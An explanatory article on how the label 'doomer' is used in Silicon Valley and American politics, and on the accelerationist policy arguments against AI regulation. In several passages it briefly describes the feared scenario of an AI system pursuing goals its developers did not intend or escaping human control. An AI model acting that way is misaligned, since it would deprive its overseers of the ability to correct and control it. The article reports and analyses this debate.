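# The "doomer" label in Silicon Valley and the policy argument for faster AI development

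## What "doomer" means and whom it is applied to

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a "doomer" is someone who thinks that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The word is mostly an insult. Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible under few legal limits, use it most, and they often extend it to anyone who wants governments to regulate AI. The people they call doomers usually describe themselves as working on AI safety, and "safety advocate" is a neutral name for most of them.

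The quarrel started on internet forums and among San Francisco start-ups and has since entered American national politics. In September 2026 President Donald Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview at a summit run by the technology podcast *All-In*. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as a "hoax", to a raucous reception. Three days earlier, the podcast's hosts had spent much of an episode on what they portrayed as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

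### From peak oil to AI

The term "doomer" is older than the AI debate. By 2008 people were using it on internet forums about peak oil, where members expected oil to run short and society to then collapse. Some called themselves doomers. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian, ran a website that urged readers to eat lower on the food chain, adapt their homes and consider not having children.

In September 2018, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, depicted the "doomer" as a cartoon man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had stopped trying. He was one of a group of mocking characters whose names borrowed the ending of "boomer". A year later, the word reached general readers through the debate over a *New Yorker* essay in which the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued that it was too late to avert climate catastrophe.

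The word "doomer" already suggested resignation when it entered debates about AI around 2022 and 2023. It fits its new targets badly, since most of them are lobbying, protesting or doing research because they think people can still change the outcome.

### P(doom)

AI researchers use "P(doom)" to mean a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The name follows the notation of probability theory, where P(X) is the probability of an event X. By "doom", people usually mean human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The shorthand probably goes back to a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in better reasoning, many of whom worried about AI early.

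Estimating the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe stayed a private habit until 2023. That year OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI, and journalists began asking prominent people for their estimates. In a survey the same year, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or similarly severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 14.4 percent.

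There is no standard way to calculate a P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* explains that each figure rests on one person's judgment of how soon powerful AI will come, how hard it will be to align (to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) and how well governments will cope. People are also often estimating different things. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, said in 2023 that there was about a 50 percent chance of humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but about a 20 percent chance of extinction. Hinton has given a figure of more than 50 percent based on his own judgment alone, and 10 to 20 percent after taking other people's views into account.

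Estimates of the risk of disaster from AI depend on the conditions attached to them as much as on the definition of disaster. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, puts the risk at 50 percent, but only if someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A person who agrees with him and sees a 40 percent chance that anyone builds it within ten years would put the risk from AI built in that period at 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, leaving aside other routes to disaster. Newspaper lists that set such numbers side by side, from below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to above 95 percent for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, give a fair idea of the spread of opinion but little more.

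The numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. In a statement that TechSpot reproduced, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from current models low.

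Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, Fortune (2026) found, compared with 6.1 million for a nearly identical resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024. People more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. The new audience also heard the warning differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that "10 percent" can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but to an outsider it sounds like an aircraft maker announcing that one plane in ten will crash. The *All-In* hosts attributed the outcry to a doomer campaign.

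### Effective accelerationism and "decel"

The people who did most to turn "doomer" into an insult belonged to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that advocated faster technological progress. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced the movement in a May 2022 post, which The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded an AI hardware company, Extropic. The movement's name is a pun on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work.

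In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) based e/acc on a contested theory by the physicist Jeremy England. On their reading, the universe favors matter that captures energy and uses it up, which living things do well, and intelligence and markets continue the process. They argue that regulation obstructs this process because top-down rules reduce the variety from which better technologies emerge, so people should help it along instead of restraining it. They also declared no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligent life, so some e/acc supporters would not count the replacement of humans by machines as doom.

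*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement's founding text, calls its opponents "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" and does not use the word "doomer". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at any task. Within about a year and a half, the movement had shorter names for both groups. It used "decel", from "decelerationist", for anyone it thought was hindering progress, and Fortune (2023) noted that a favorite target was people who wanted to slow AI down for the sake of human safety. The investor Joe Lonsdale, an ally, later described e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements", grouping people who fear AI with people who want to shrink the economy for ecological reasons.

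Of the two insults, "doomer" refers to a forecast and "decel" to a policy. A person can believe the forecast while building AI for a living, as Hubinger does, or can want slower development because of jobs or electricity bills without expecting extinction. Pairing the words makes it easy to assume that anyone who holds one view holds the other.

The vocabulary reached a wider public through a crisis at OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Some board members had ties to EA, and e/acc supporters saw the dismissal as an attempt to halt AI. Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that one young entrepreneur called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo" and that Verdon wrote that no one would trust doomers again. But a person familiar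 with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in the decision, and that the directors mainly feared Altman was putting himself beyond their supervision.

The correction did little to stop people from using the word. Prospect, a British magazine, explained the affair as an apparent clash between "doomers" and accelerationists, using both terms as ordinary names for schools of thought.

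### The views the word lumps together

What people called doomers actually ask for varies a great deal, and four policy tools recur in the argument:

- Disclosure rules oblige AI developers to report what their models can do, what dangers they have found and how they manage them.
- Pre-release review lets a government, or testers it approves, examine a powerful model before the public can use it; the White House considered this in May 2026, and Basu reports that Trump then watered down a plan for 90-day reviews.
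- A pause stops or slows the development of the most capable models, either for a fixed period or until developers meet some condition.
- Preemption is a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject; Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that Congress refused to bar the states from regulating AI for a decade, and that Trump tried to get the same result by executive order in December 2025.

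Safety advocates differ over the first three. Accelerationists are the main supporters of the fourth.

Yudkowsky fits the word's literal meaning best. He founded the Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks catastrophe is nearly certain if AI development continues. He has called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, enforced by military action if necessary, arguing that even nuclear war would be less dangerous than uncontrolled superintelligence.

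Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is a different kind of belief, since it makes survival the most likely outcome. A middling estimate like his is evidently compatible with both mild and severe demands. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but mentioned no law. In October 2025 he went further and signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

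Some politicians demand limits on AI without estimating the probability of catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence and called a briefing for fellow senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers", Axios reported. The bill would also pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was far from that position in the summer of 2025. He was asking for rules on AI, but the measure his company singled out was a national transparency standard, a disclosure rule that would also have applied to Anthropic. Accelerationists still called him a doomer. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he told an interviewer (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He said he wanted the benefits of AI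 quickly because his father had died of an illness that became largely curable a few years later.

Amodei's position then changed. In a June 2026 interview, he proposed letting the government block the deployment of unsafe AI "in a narrow way" (Good Morning America, *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its competitors around the world agreed and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). By August he was endorsing a central regulator modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers (Semafor, *Amodei addresses AI backlash*, 2026). On September 12 he called on the whole industry to slow down (Zhou, *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, 2026). His critics had already called him a "doomer" when he wanted little more than disclosure, so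 the label alone doesn't show which of these policies a person supports.

Other people want regulation because of harm AI is doing now to workers, children or privacy. Evan Greer directs Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for its campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare. She trusts neither the companies nor their promises to regulate themselves. In the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she demanded strict regulation to hold AI companies accountable for harm already done and prevent more.

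Some accelerationists share these worries. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who supports e/acc, told Dodds that he feared job losses in countries such as Pakistan and Indonesia, where clerical work for foreign clients is a large part of the economy. Dispatches observed that by March 2026 Trump was also making gestures toward child safety rules. Neither man is considered a doomer, so concern about jobs or children is not enough to earn someone the label.

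Research on public debate gives little support to a simple division into two camps. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that one of the main debates about AI is whether to slow it down or speed it up. But they also cite earlier work by Gilardi and colleagues, who proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate harm to society, and a balance of risks. Greer's complaint belongs to the third, which a division into doomers and accelerationists leaves out.

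Few of the people described here accept the label. Amodei rejects it but applies it to others, and has called the argument of certain "doomers" that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reported that he distanced himself in a January 2026 essay from the "doomerism" that he thinks peaked in 2023 and 2024. One exception is Liron Shapira, host of the interview show *Doom Debates*, who called himself an "AI doomer" in the title of a 2025 episode. Some people in Berkeley's AI safety offices have also used the word among themselves without contempt, but the writer Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed, thinks it has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley at large.

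The most pessimistic group has no agreed name of its own, which is part of the difficulty. Yudkowsky came to think that "AI safety" had drifted toward other causes and promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead. Few people adopted it, and at least one critic has offered to stop using "doomer" once the people it describes settle on another name.

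## The case made by those who use the label

Accelerationists who call someone a doomer are usually doing more than describing a mood. They are making one or more of four claims:

- Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are speculative, and earlier panics about technology proved wrong.
- Delay has a price of its own, in lives and in wealth.
- The people who issue the warnings stand to gain from them.
- The warnings come from an organized ideological movement that wants control of the technology.

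Evidence about AI could support or weaken the claims about forecasts and delay. The claims about financial gain and ideology are about the people giving the warnings. They may be a good reason to check a warning more carefully, but someone with a financial or ideological motive can still be right about the risk.

In two 2023 essays, the investor Marc Andreessen argued for the claims about forecasts, delay and gain. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which backs AI companies. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, is the main source of the claim about an organized movement. He co-hosts *All-In* and, as Basu recounts, was President Trump's "AI czar" for the first year of Trump's second term.

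### Past panics and untestable forecasts

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off what he calls a moral panic, a fear that spreads from person to person until people believe that a new technology will destroy society. He cites Pessimists Archive, which documents such episodes. He concedes that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. But he objects that a panic inflates a possibly legitimate concern until people can no longer deal sensibly with serious ones.

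The strength of this historical evidence depends on who picks the cases. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where the Archive keeps them. A collection of failed warnings cannot show how often warnings fail. Someone would also have to list the warnings that came true, and then argue that AI resembles the technologies on the list. No such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

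The argument from failed prophecies reappeared in September 2026. In the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, Marc Hyden compared the latest AI warnings to the supposed Mayan calendar prediction that the world would end in December 2012. He concluded that AI companies should regulate themselves.

Andreessen also argues that it is a "category error" to think AI will decide to kill people. Evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, he says, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it will no more come to life than a toaster will. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine to acquire an animal's instincts, but most safety advocates fear instead that a capable system will pursue goals its developers did not intend. Whether AI systems are alive is irrelevant to that concern, and only evidence about how they act can show whether such behavior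 is likely.

Andreessen's most serious objection is that the forecasts are unscientific. He asks what hypothesis anyone could test, what would prove it false, and how people would know that they were getting into a danger zone. He complains that the usual answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!" His objection is partly right about P(doom) estimates. If a researcher puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 percent and the decade passes safely, the outcome does not refute the estimate, because it gave survival a 90 percent chance. But Andreessen does not name an observation that would change his own mind either.

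A forecast with a date is easier to check. Hyden quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Because Coxon said "could", he won't strictly have been wrong if that doesn't happen, but people will still be able to compare 2027 with what he expected.

Andreessen rejects the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, end work or produce crippling inequality. He stretches the word "doomer" to cover several of them, as in "automation-kills-jobs doomers". But he agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He would respond by enforcing existing laws against hacking, theft and terrorism, and by using AI for defense. He thinks a ban would be worse than useless. He argues that anyone can learn to build AI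 from free courses and open-source code, so a government could stop its spread only by watching every computer. This argument applies better to small models than to frontier AI, which needs large data centers that are hard to hide.

Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, also relies on existing law, modified as needed. He argues that AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, communications, commerce and national security, so it is a mistake to treat it as one technology. Lina Khan, a critic of the large technology companies who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has likewise pointed out that existing laws contain no exemption for AI, though she would pursue new rules alongside them. Supporters of relying on existing law alone have to show that the prospect of prosecution prevents enough harm in advance, because punishing someone after a large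 enough disaster would help little.

### The cost of delay

Four months after his first essay, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He called deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

He argues that economic growth comes from more people, more use of natural resources, or better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so technology is the only lasting source of growth. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could speed up progress in almost every field. His main example is medicine, which he describes as still in the stone age, and he also expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. By this argument, every year without sufficiently capable AI, people die of causes it could have removed and everyone is poorer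 than necessary. He adds that AI will raise wages by making workers more productive, a claim that needs separate economic evidence.

Andreessen responds to the suspicion that investors would take most of the gains by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the economic value it produces. The other 98 percent goes to the rest of society. If AI follows the same pattern, faster development that earns investors billions would be worth about fifty times as much to the public. But the ratio is based on past innovations, and Andreessen offers no separate estimate for AI.

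The argument draws attention to people politicians easily overlook. Someone injured by a dangerous product can sue or complain to a newspaper, but someone who dies because a treatment arrived three years late usually never learns that it could have existed. Safety advocates also see the argument's appeal. Dario Amodei made much the same point when he spoke of his father's death.

The weight that the harm from delay deserves, however, depends on forecasts of the risk from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that slowing AI by a year would cause 600,000 deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would prevent as many deaths as it caused, on average, if it lowered the probability of human extinction by 0.0075 percentage points (600,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000). Yann LeCun, who puts the whole risk below 0.01 percent, would have good reason to doubt that any delay could lower it that much. But for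 someone who accepts 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the delay would need to remove less than one five-hundredth of the risk. This calculation leaves out wealth, future generations, and the possibility that a delay would increase the danger, for instance by letting less careful developers catch up.

Even if slowing AI leads to some deaths, it could prevent more. Fortune (2023) made this objection in a column the day after the manifesto appeared, asking about "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end". It also doubted that anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. An accelerationist could reply that medical researchers increasingly use the same general-purpose models that a pause would hold back.

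Settling that point would require estimates of how long each policy would delay each use of AI. Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" covers both a disclosure rule that might delay a new model by days and a pause that might delay it by years.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's claim that the warnings serve somebody's interests draws on an established idea in economics, "Baptists and bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase in 1983 for an alliance behind many regulations. During Prohibition in the 1920s, Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol because they believed drink was destroying society. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, profited from the ban because it shut down their lawful competitors. The two groups did not need to like each other, or even meet, to keep the law in place.

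In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. "Strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it," he writes. The bootleggers are chief executives of AI companies who would make more money if regulation kept out competitors. If a law required every developer to obtain a license and carry out expensive tests, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay, but a start-up might not be able to, and volunteers who release free models almost certainly couldn't. The large company would then face fewer rivals. Andreessen calls the result a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

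Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and know what they want from a law, while the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers promised that it would deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. He concludes that even when the Baptists are right about a danger, regulation ends up serving the bootleggers.

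So far the argument is a prediction of regulatory capture, and it does not require anyone to be lying. People can test it on a particular bill by looking at which companies would have to comply, what compliance would cost a small one, who lobbied for each clause, and whether the market became more concentrated after the law took effect. The size of the banks after 2010 is weak evidence on its own, because they might have grown even more without the law passed that year.

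Andreessen also suggests that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups or news organizations pay them to attack AI. He writes that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that people should treat their statements accordingly. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave to support the accusation and found a Stanford project that had examined the benefits of AI as well as its dangers.

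Andreessen proposes a different motive for people who build AI while warning about it. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atomic bomb and later agonized over it: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this reading, an AI executive who warns of extinction is boasting about the product's power. Andreessen advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words."

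Andreessen writes that it is not enough to identify the actors and "impugn their motives", and he promises to judge the arguments on their merits. But a few paragraphs later he questions the motives of those who fear extinction. He justifies this by saying that their position is unscientific and extreme, and that some of them already call for violence.

Evidence that money shapes the warnings would have to show that people changed their views when funding arrived, or that independent researchers with the same expertise see less danger, and a list of salaries shows neither. Opponents reply that the same suspicion would apply to investors in AI, including Andreessen.

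### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, Sacks wrote on X that public distrust of AI in America was not organic. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his account of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a name that echoes President Eisenhower's warning about a "military-industrial complex". Sacks argued that a few billionaires in the effective altruism movement had frightened the public with $1 billion in "propaganda money".

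He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies communication and writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. She has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it, and she traces much of their money to a small circle of donors. These donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and went to prison for fraud.

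Much of this funding is on the public record. In *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's "AI panic", Weiss-Blatt used grant databases to count about $500 million that EA organizations had given since 2014 to reduce existential risk from AI. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Moskovitz runs with Cari Tuna. By Weiss-Blatt's count, Open Philanthropy also provided more than 90 percent of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

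The $1 billion figure depends on counting $665 million that belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. In a post reproduced on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two summaries of the funding, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, had left this money out. Including it brings the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and it makes up more than half of the smaller total.

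This sum may not belong in a count of EA money. In her Techdirt article, Weiss-Blatt attributed nearly 90 percent of the institute's funds to Elon Musk, who is not among the EA donors named above. The two statements may refer to different years. Anyone using the total to measure propaganda would also have to separate what the institute owns from what it has spent on AI, and spending on research from spending on publicity.

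Other grants connect EA with government and with the AI companies. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quoted reporting on two grants that Open Philanthropy made that year to RAND, an influential Washington think tank: $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million for work on biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over both. He had previously overseen technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board.

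Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He adds that *Time* found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early employees and funders.

These links show that some of the same people and money turn up in research institutes, government and AI companies, but they do not show what the network wants. Naked Capitalism, a blog about finance and politics, accused it of obtaining policies that favor Silicon Valley, while Sacks accuses it of seeking rules that would handicap American AI companies. Open Philanthropy funded alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which seems a strange way to stop AI development, though it could be a way to influence it.

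Shared funding does not prove coordination. Weiss-Blatt regards the network as "top down", not a grassroots movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggest. Weiss-Blatt's map includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs that use similar language but do not necessarily act together. Evidence for Sacks's stronger claim would include grant agreements that required recipients to reach particular conclusions, or messages in which they planned a joint campaign. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organization supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks of AI and realize its benefits.

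Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries also differ in media, politics and recent economic growth, among other things. A better test would follow American opinion over time, or compare people who had seen the funded messages with similar people who had not.

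Weiss-Blatt's count excluded grants for work on jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation, so if the campaign had worked as Sacks believes, extinction should have been prominent among Americans' worries. Adelstein thought that in 2025 most people were more concerned about cheating, bias and job loss than about extinction. However, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports a *Politico* poll showing that by September 2026, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Coxon's resignation had already become national news by then, so it is hard to say how much earlier funding contributed.

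### From a mood to a named movement

Andreessen's first essay of 2023 was mostly about panic, but he also called concern about AI risk a "cult" with wealthy donors and compared it to movements that expect the world to end and a purified one to follow. He took a milder line in his manifesto that October. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, he wrote that his enemies were "bad ideas" and not bad people, and he listed "existential risk" among those ideas. Some readers found even that list excessive. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) found that he "jumps the shark" near the end.

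Sacks also shifted his focus back and forth. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that in August 2025 he disputed a "doomer" narrative about AI escaping human control. Three months later, he accused a network of named donors. In January 2026, he again worried about a state of mind, warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

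A violent attack made the language harsher. Accelerationists blamed doomers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky for radicalizing young people. On the day of the attack, Andreessen wrote that those who preach "an apocalypse cult" bear "moral and legal responsibility" for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of the cult leader Charles Manson (quoted in Religion News Service, May 2026). In 2023 he had asked people to discount what doomers said, but now he was suggesting that the law should hold some of them responsible for other people's crimes. To justify that, he would need evidence about what the attacker had read and whether anyone had encouraged violence.

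Coxon's resignation then brought the accusations into the federal government. He announced it on X on September 8, 2026, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Hopkins, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger replied that he was correct.

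Sacks went beyond the *All-In* hosts' charge that the outcry was a campaign and suggested that the resignation itself was "orchestrated". Hallas (2026) reported the accusation on September 16 in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The accusation adds hidden organization to the older charge of self-interest, since the "major players" of the headline would be the bootleggers in Andreessen's scheme. To support it, Sacks would need messages, payments or plans that predated Coxon's post. Hubinger's quick agreement is not evidence of a plan, because colleagues who share a worry can say so without arranging it. A company that staged the resignation would also have had to accept being publicly accused of recklessness.

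By the weekend, Amodei and other chief executives were calling for slower development or more attention to safety. Trump rejected the idea on Truth Social. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. On Monday, September 14, he called Jensen Huang. "The robots will not be taking over," he told Huang. "The whole thing is a hoax." Scribner notes that he also compared the fears to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments.

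Trump's "hoax" is a stronger claim than any Andreessen needed in 2023. A hoax requires people to spread a story they know is false, but a forecast can be badly wrong without anyone lying. Andreessen's argument about Baptists depends on their being sincere. If Trump is right, they are all bootleggers, and it is hard to explain why researchers such as Coxon would give up well-paid jobs.

In the same few days, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks again included effective altruist organizations in what he calls the Doomer Industrial Complex. Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the American military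 into submission.

Effective altruism is an easier political target than pessimism because it has founders, donors and members. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70 percent of the members leaned left. Three-quarters were white, more than two-thirds were men, and their average age was about 32, which makes it easy to portray them as a remote elite. Forlini thinks that opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

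The documented links make EA relevant to a debate about who influences AI policy, but they are much weaker evidence of what any one person believes. Scribner points out that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, despite the movement's role in the company's early years. To show that the movement seeks control, its accusers would have to establish who would hold power under the rules its members propose, which they cannot do by citing the members' politics, age or donors.

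## The case against the label

Someone who calls an AI researcher a doomer is judging the researcher's temperament rather than the researcher's claim that companies are building systems they may be unable to control. That claim could be true whether or not the researcher is gloomy, so the label is no reason to raise or lower an estimate of the risk.

Character is sometimes relevant. Few people can check a technical argument about AI for themselves, so they have good reason to discount a forecaster whose earlier predictions of disaster failed. But to do that fairly, they have to look up the forecaster's record. People use "doomer" without checking, and apply it as readily to Jacob Coxon, who first drew wide attention at 27, as to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades.

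### A low-status word

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, has described in detail how people in the technology industry use the word "doomer." She studies the people building AI much as an anthropologist would, going to their parties and conferences and interviewing researchers at the leading labs off the record for an hour at a time. Qureshi spoke to her on June 4, 2026 for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI safety.

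Sun says "doomer" is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, mainly among venture capitalists and start-up founders. She describes several tribes there, including effective altruists, e/acc supporters and the "progress studies" community. Many of them firmly believe that only technology has ever brought growth, prosperity and equality. Accelerationists present anyone who would slow AI down as an opponent of that belief, a "pessimistic, low agency, tech-sceptical kind of person". ("Low agency" is local slang for waiting for things to happen instead of acting.) In Sun's paraphrase, accelerationists think doomers would never have allowed the Industrial Revolution and would still be peasants.

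The word carries less stigma inside the AI labs because many people there hold the views it refers to. Sun says it is "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers that AI has about a 10 percent chance of killing everybody.

The stereotype of the doomer as tech-sceptical, passive and pessimistic fits many of its targets poorly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped invent the technology they warn about, so "tech-sceptical" is an odd description of them. Coxon gave up a well-paid job to speak out, so "passive" does not fit either. "Pessimistic" is often wrong too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 68 percent thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48 percent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, so about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) were optimists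 who took the risk of disaster seriously.

Sun also thinks the insult has taken on a partisan meaning. It comes mostly from what she calls the tech right, and she says Marc Andreessen and David Sacks use it most loosely. By her account, they have tied AI safety to "woke" identity politics and to earlier attempts to regulate technology over discrimination, civil rights and labor. A conservative who accepts that link may associate a proposal to test AI models with officials who want Facebook to censor conservatives.

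Most effective altruists lean left, as accelerationists can point out, but testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't require deciding which opinions people may post. Sun considers the insult extremely effective in Washington as well, although the history of particular bills is a better test of that than interviews.

### Does it keep people out of safety work?

Sun's most serious claim is that if young engineers learn to find caution embarrassing, fewer of them will work on safety and more will work on making AI powerful. Their choices matter because few people have the skills to build frontier AI, and companies have offered some of them packages worth $100 million. She connects this with "vice signaling", or winning admiration by seeming reckless. Her examples are the start-ups Mechanize, which promises to automate all human labor, and Cluely, whose slogan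 was "Cheat on everything."

Her evidence comes from interviews and observation, which are a good way to learn how people in the industry talk and which motives they admit to. But they can't show how many people the label has kept out of safety work, because nobody knows what those people would have done without the stigma.

Sun herself says that many young people in San Francisco worry about falling into a "permanent underclass", a half-joking term for everyone who owns no share of an AI company when human work loses its value. A friend doing a computer science PhD at Berkeley told Sun that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early to take jobs at AI labs. Sun has also watched independent writers and policy advocates leave for the labs. This financial pressure may matter more than the mockery of doomers, because someone who takes a lab job for the pay and the shares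 would probably take it either way.

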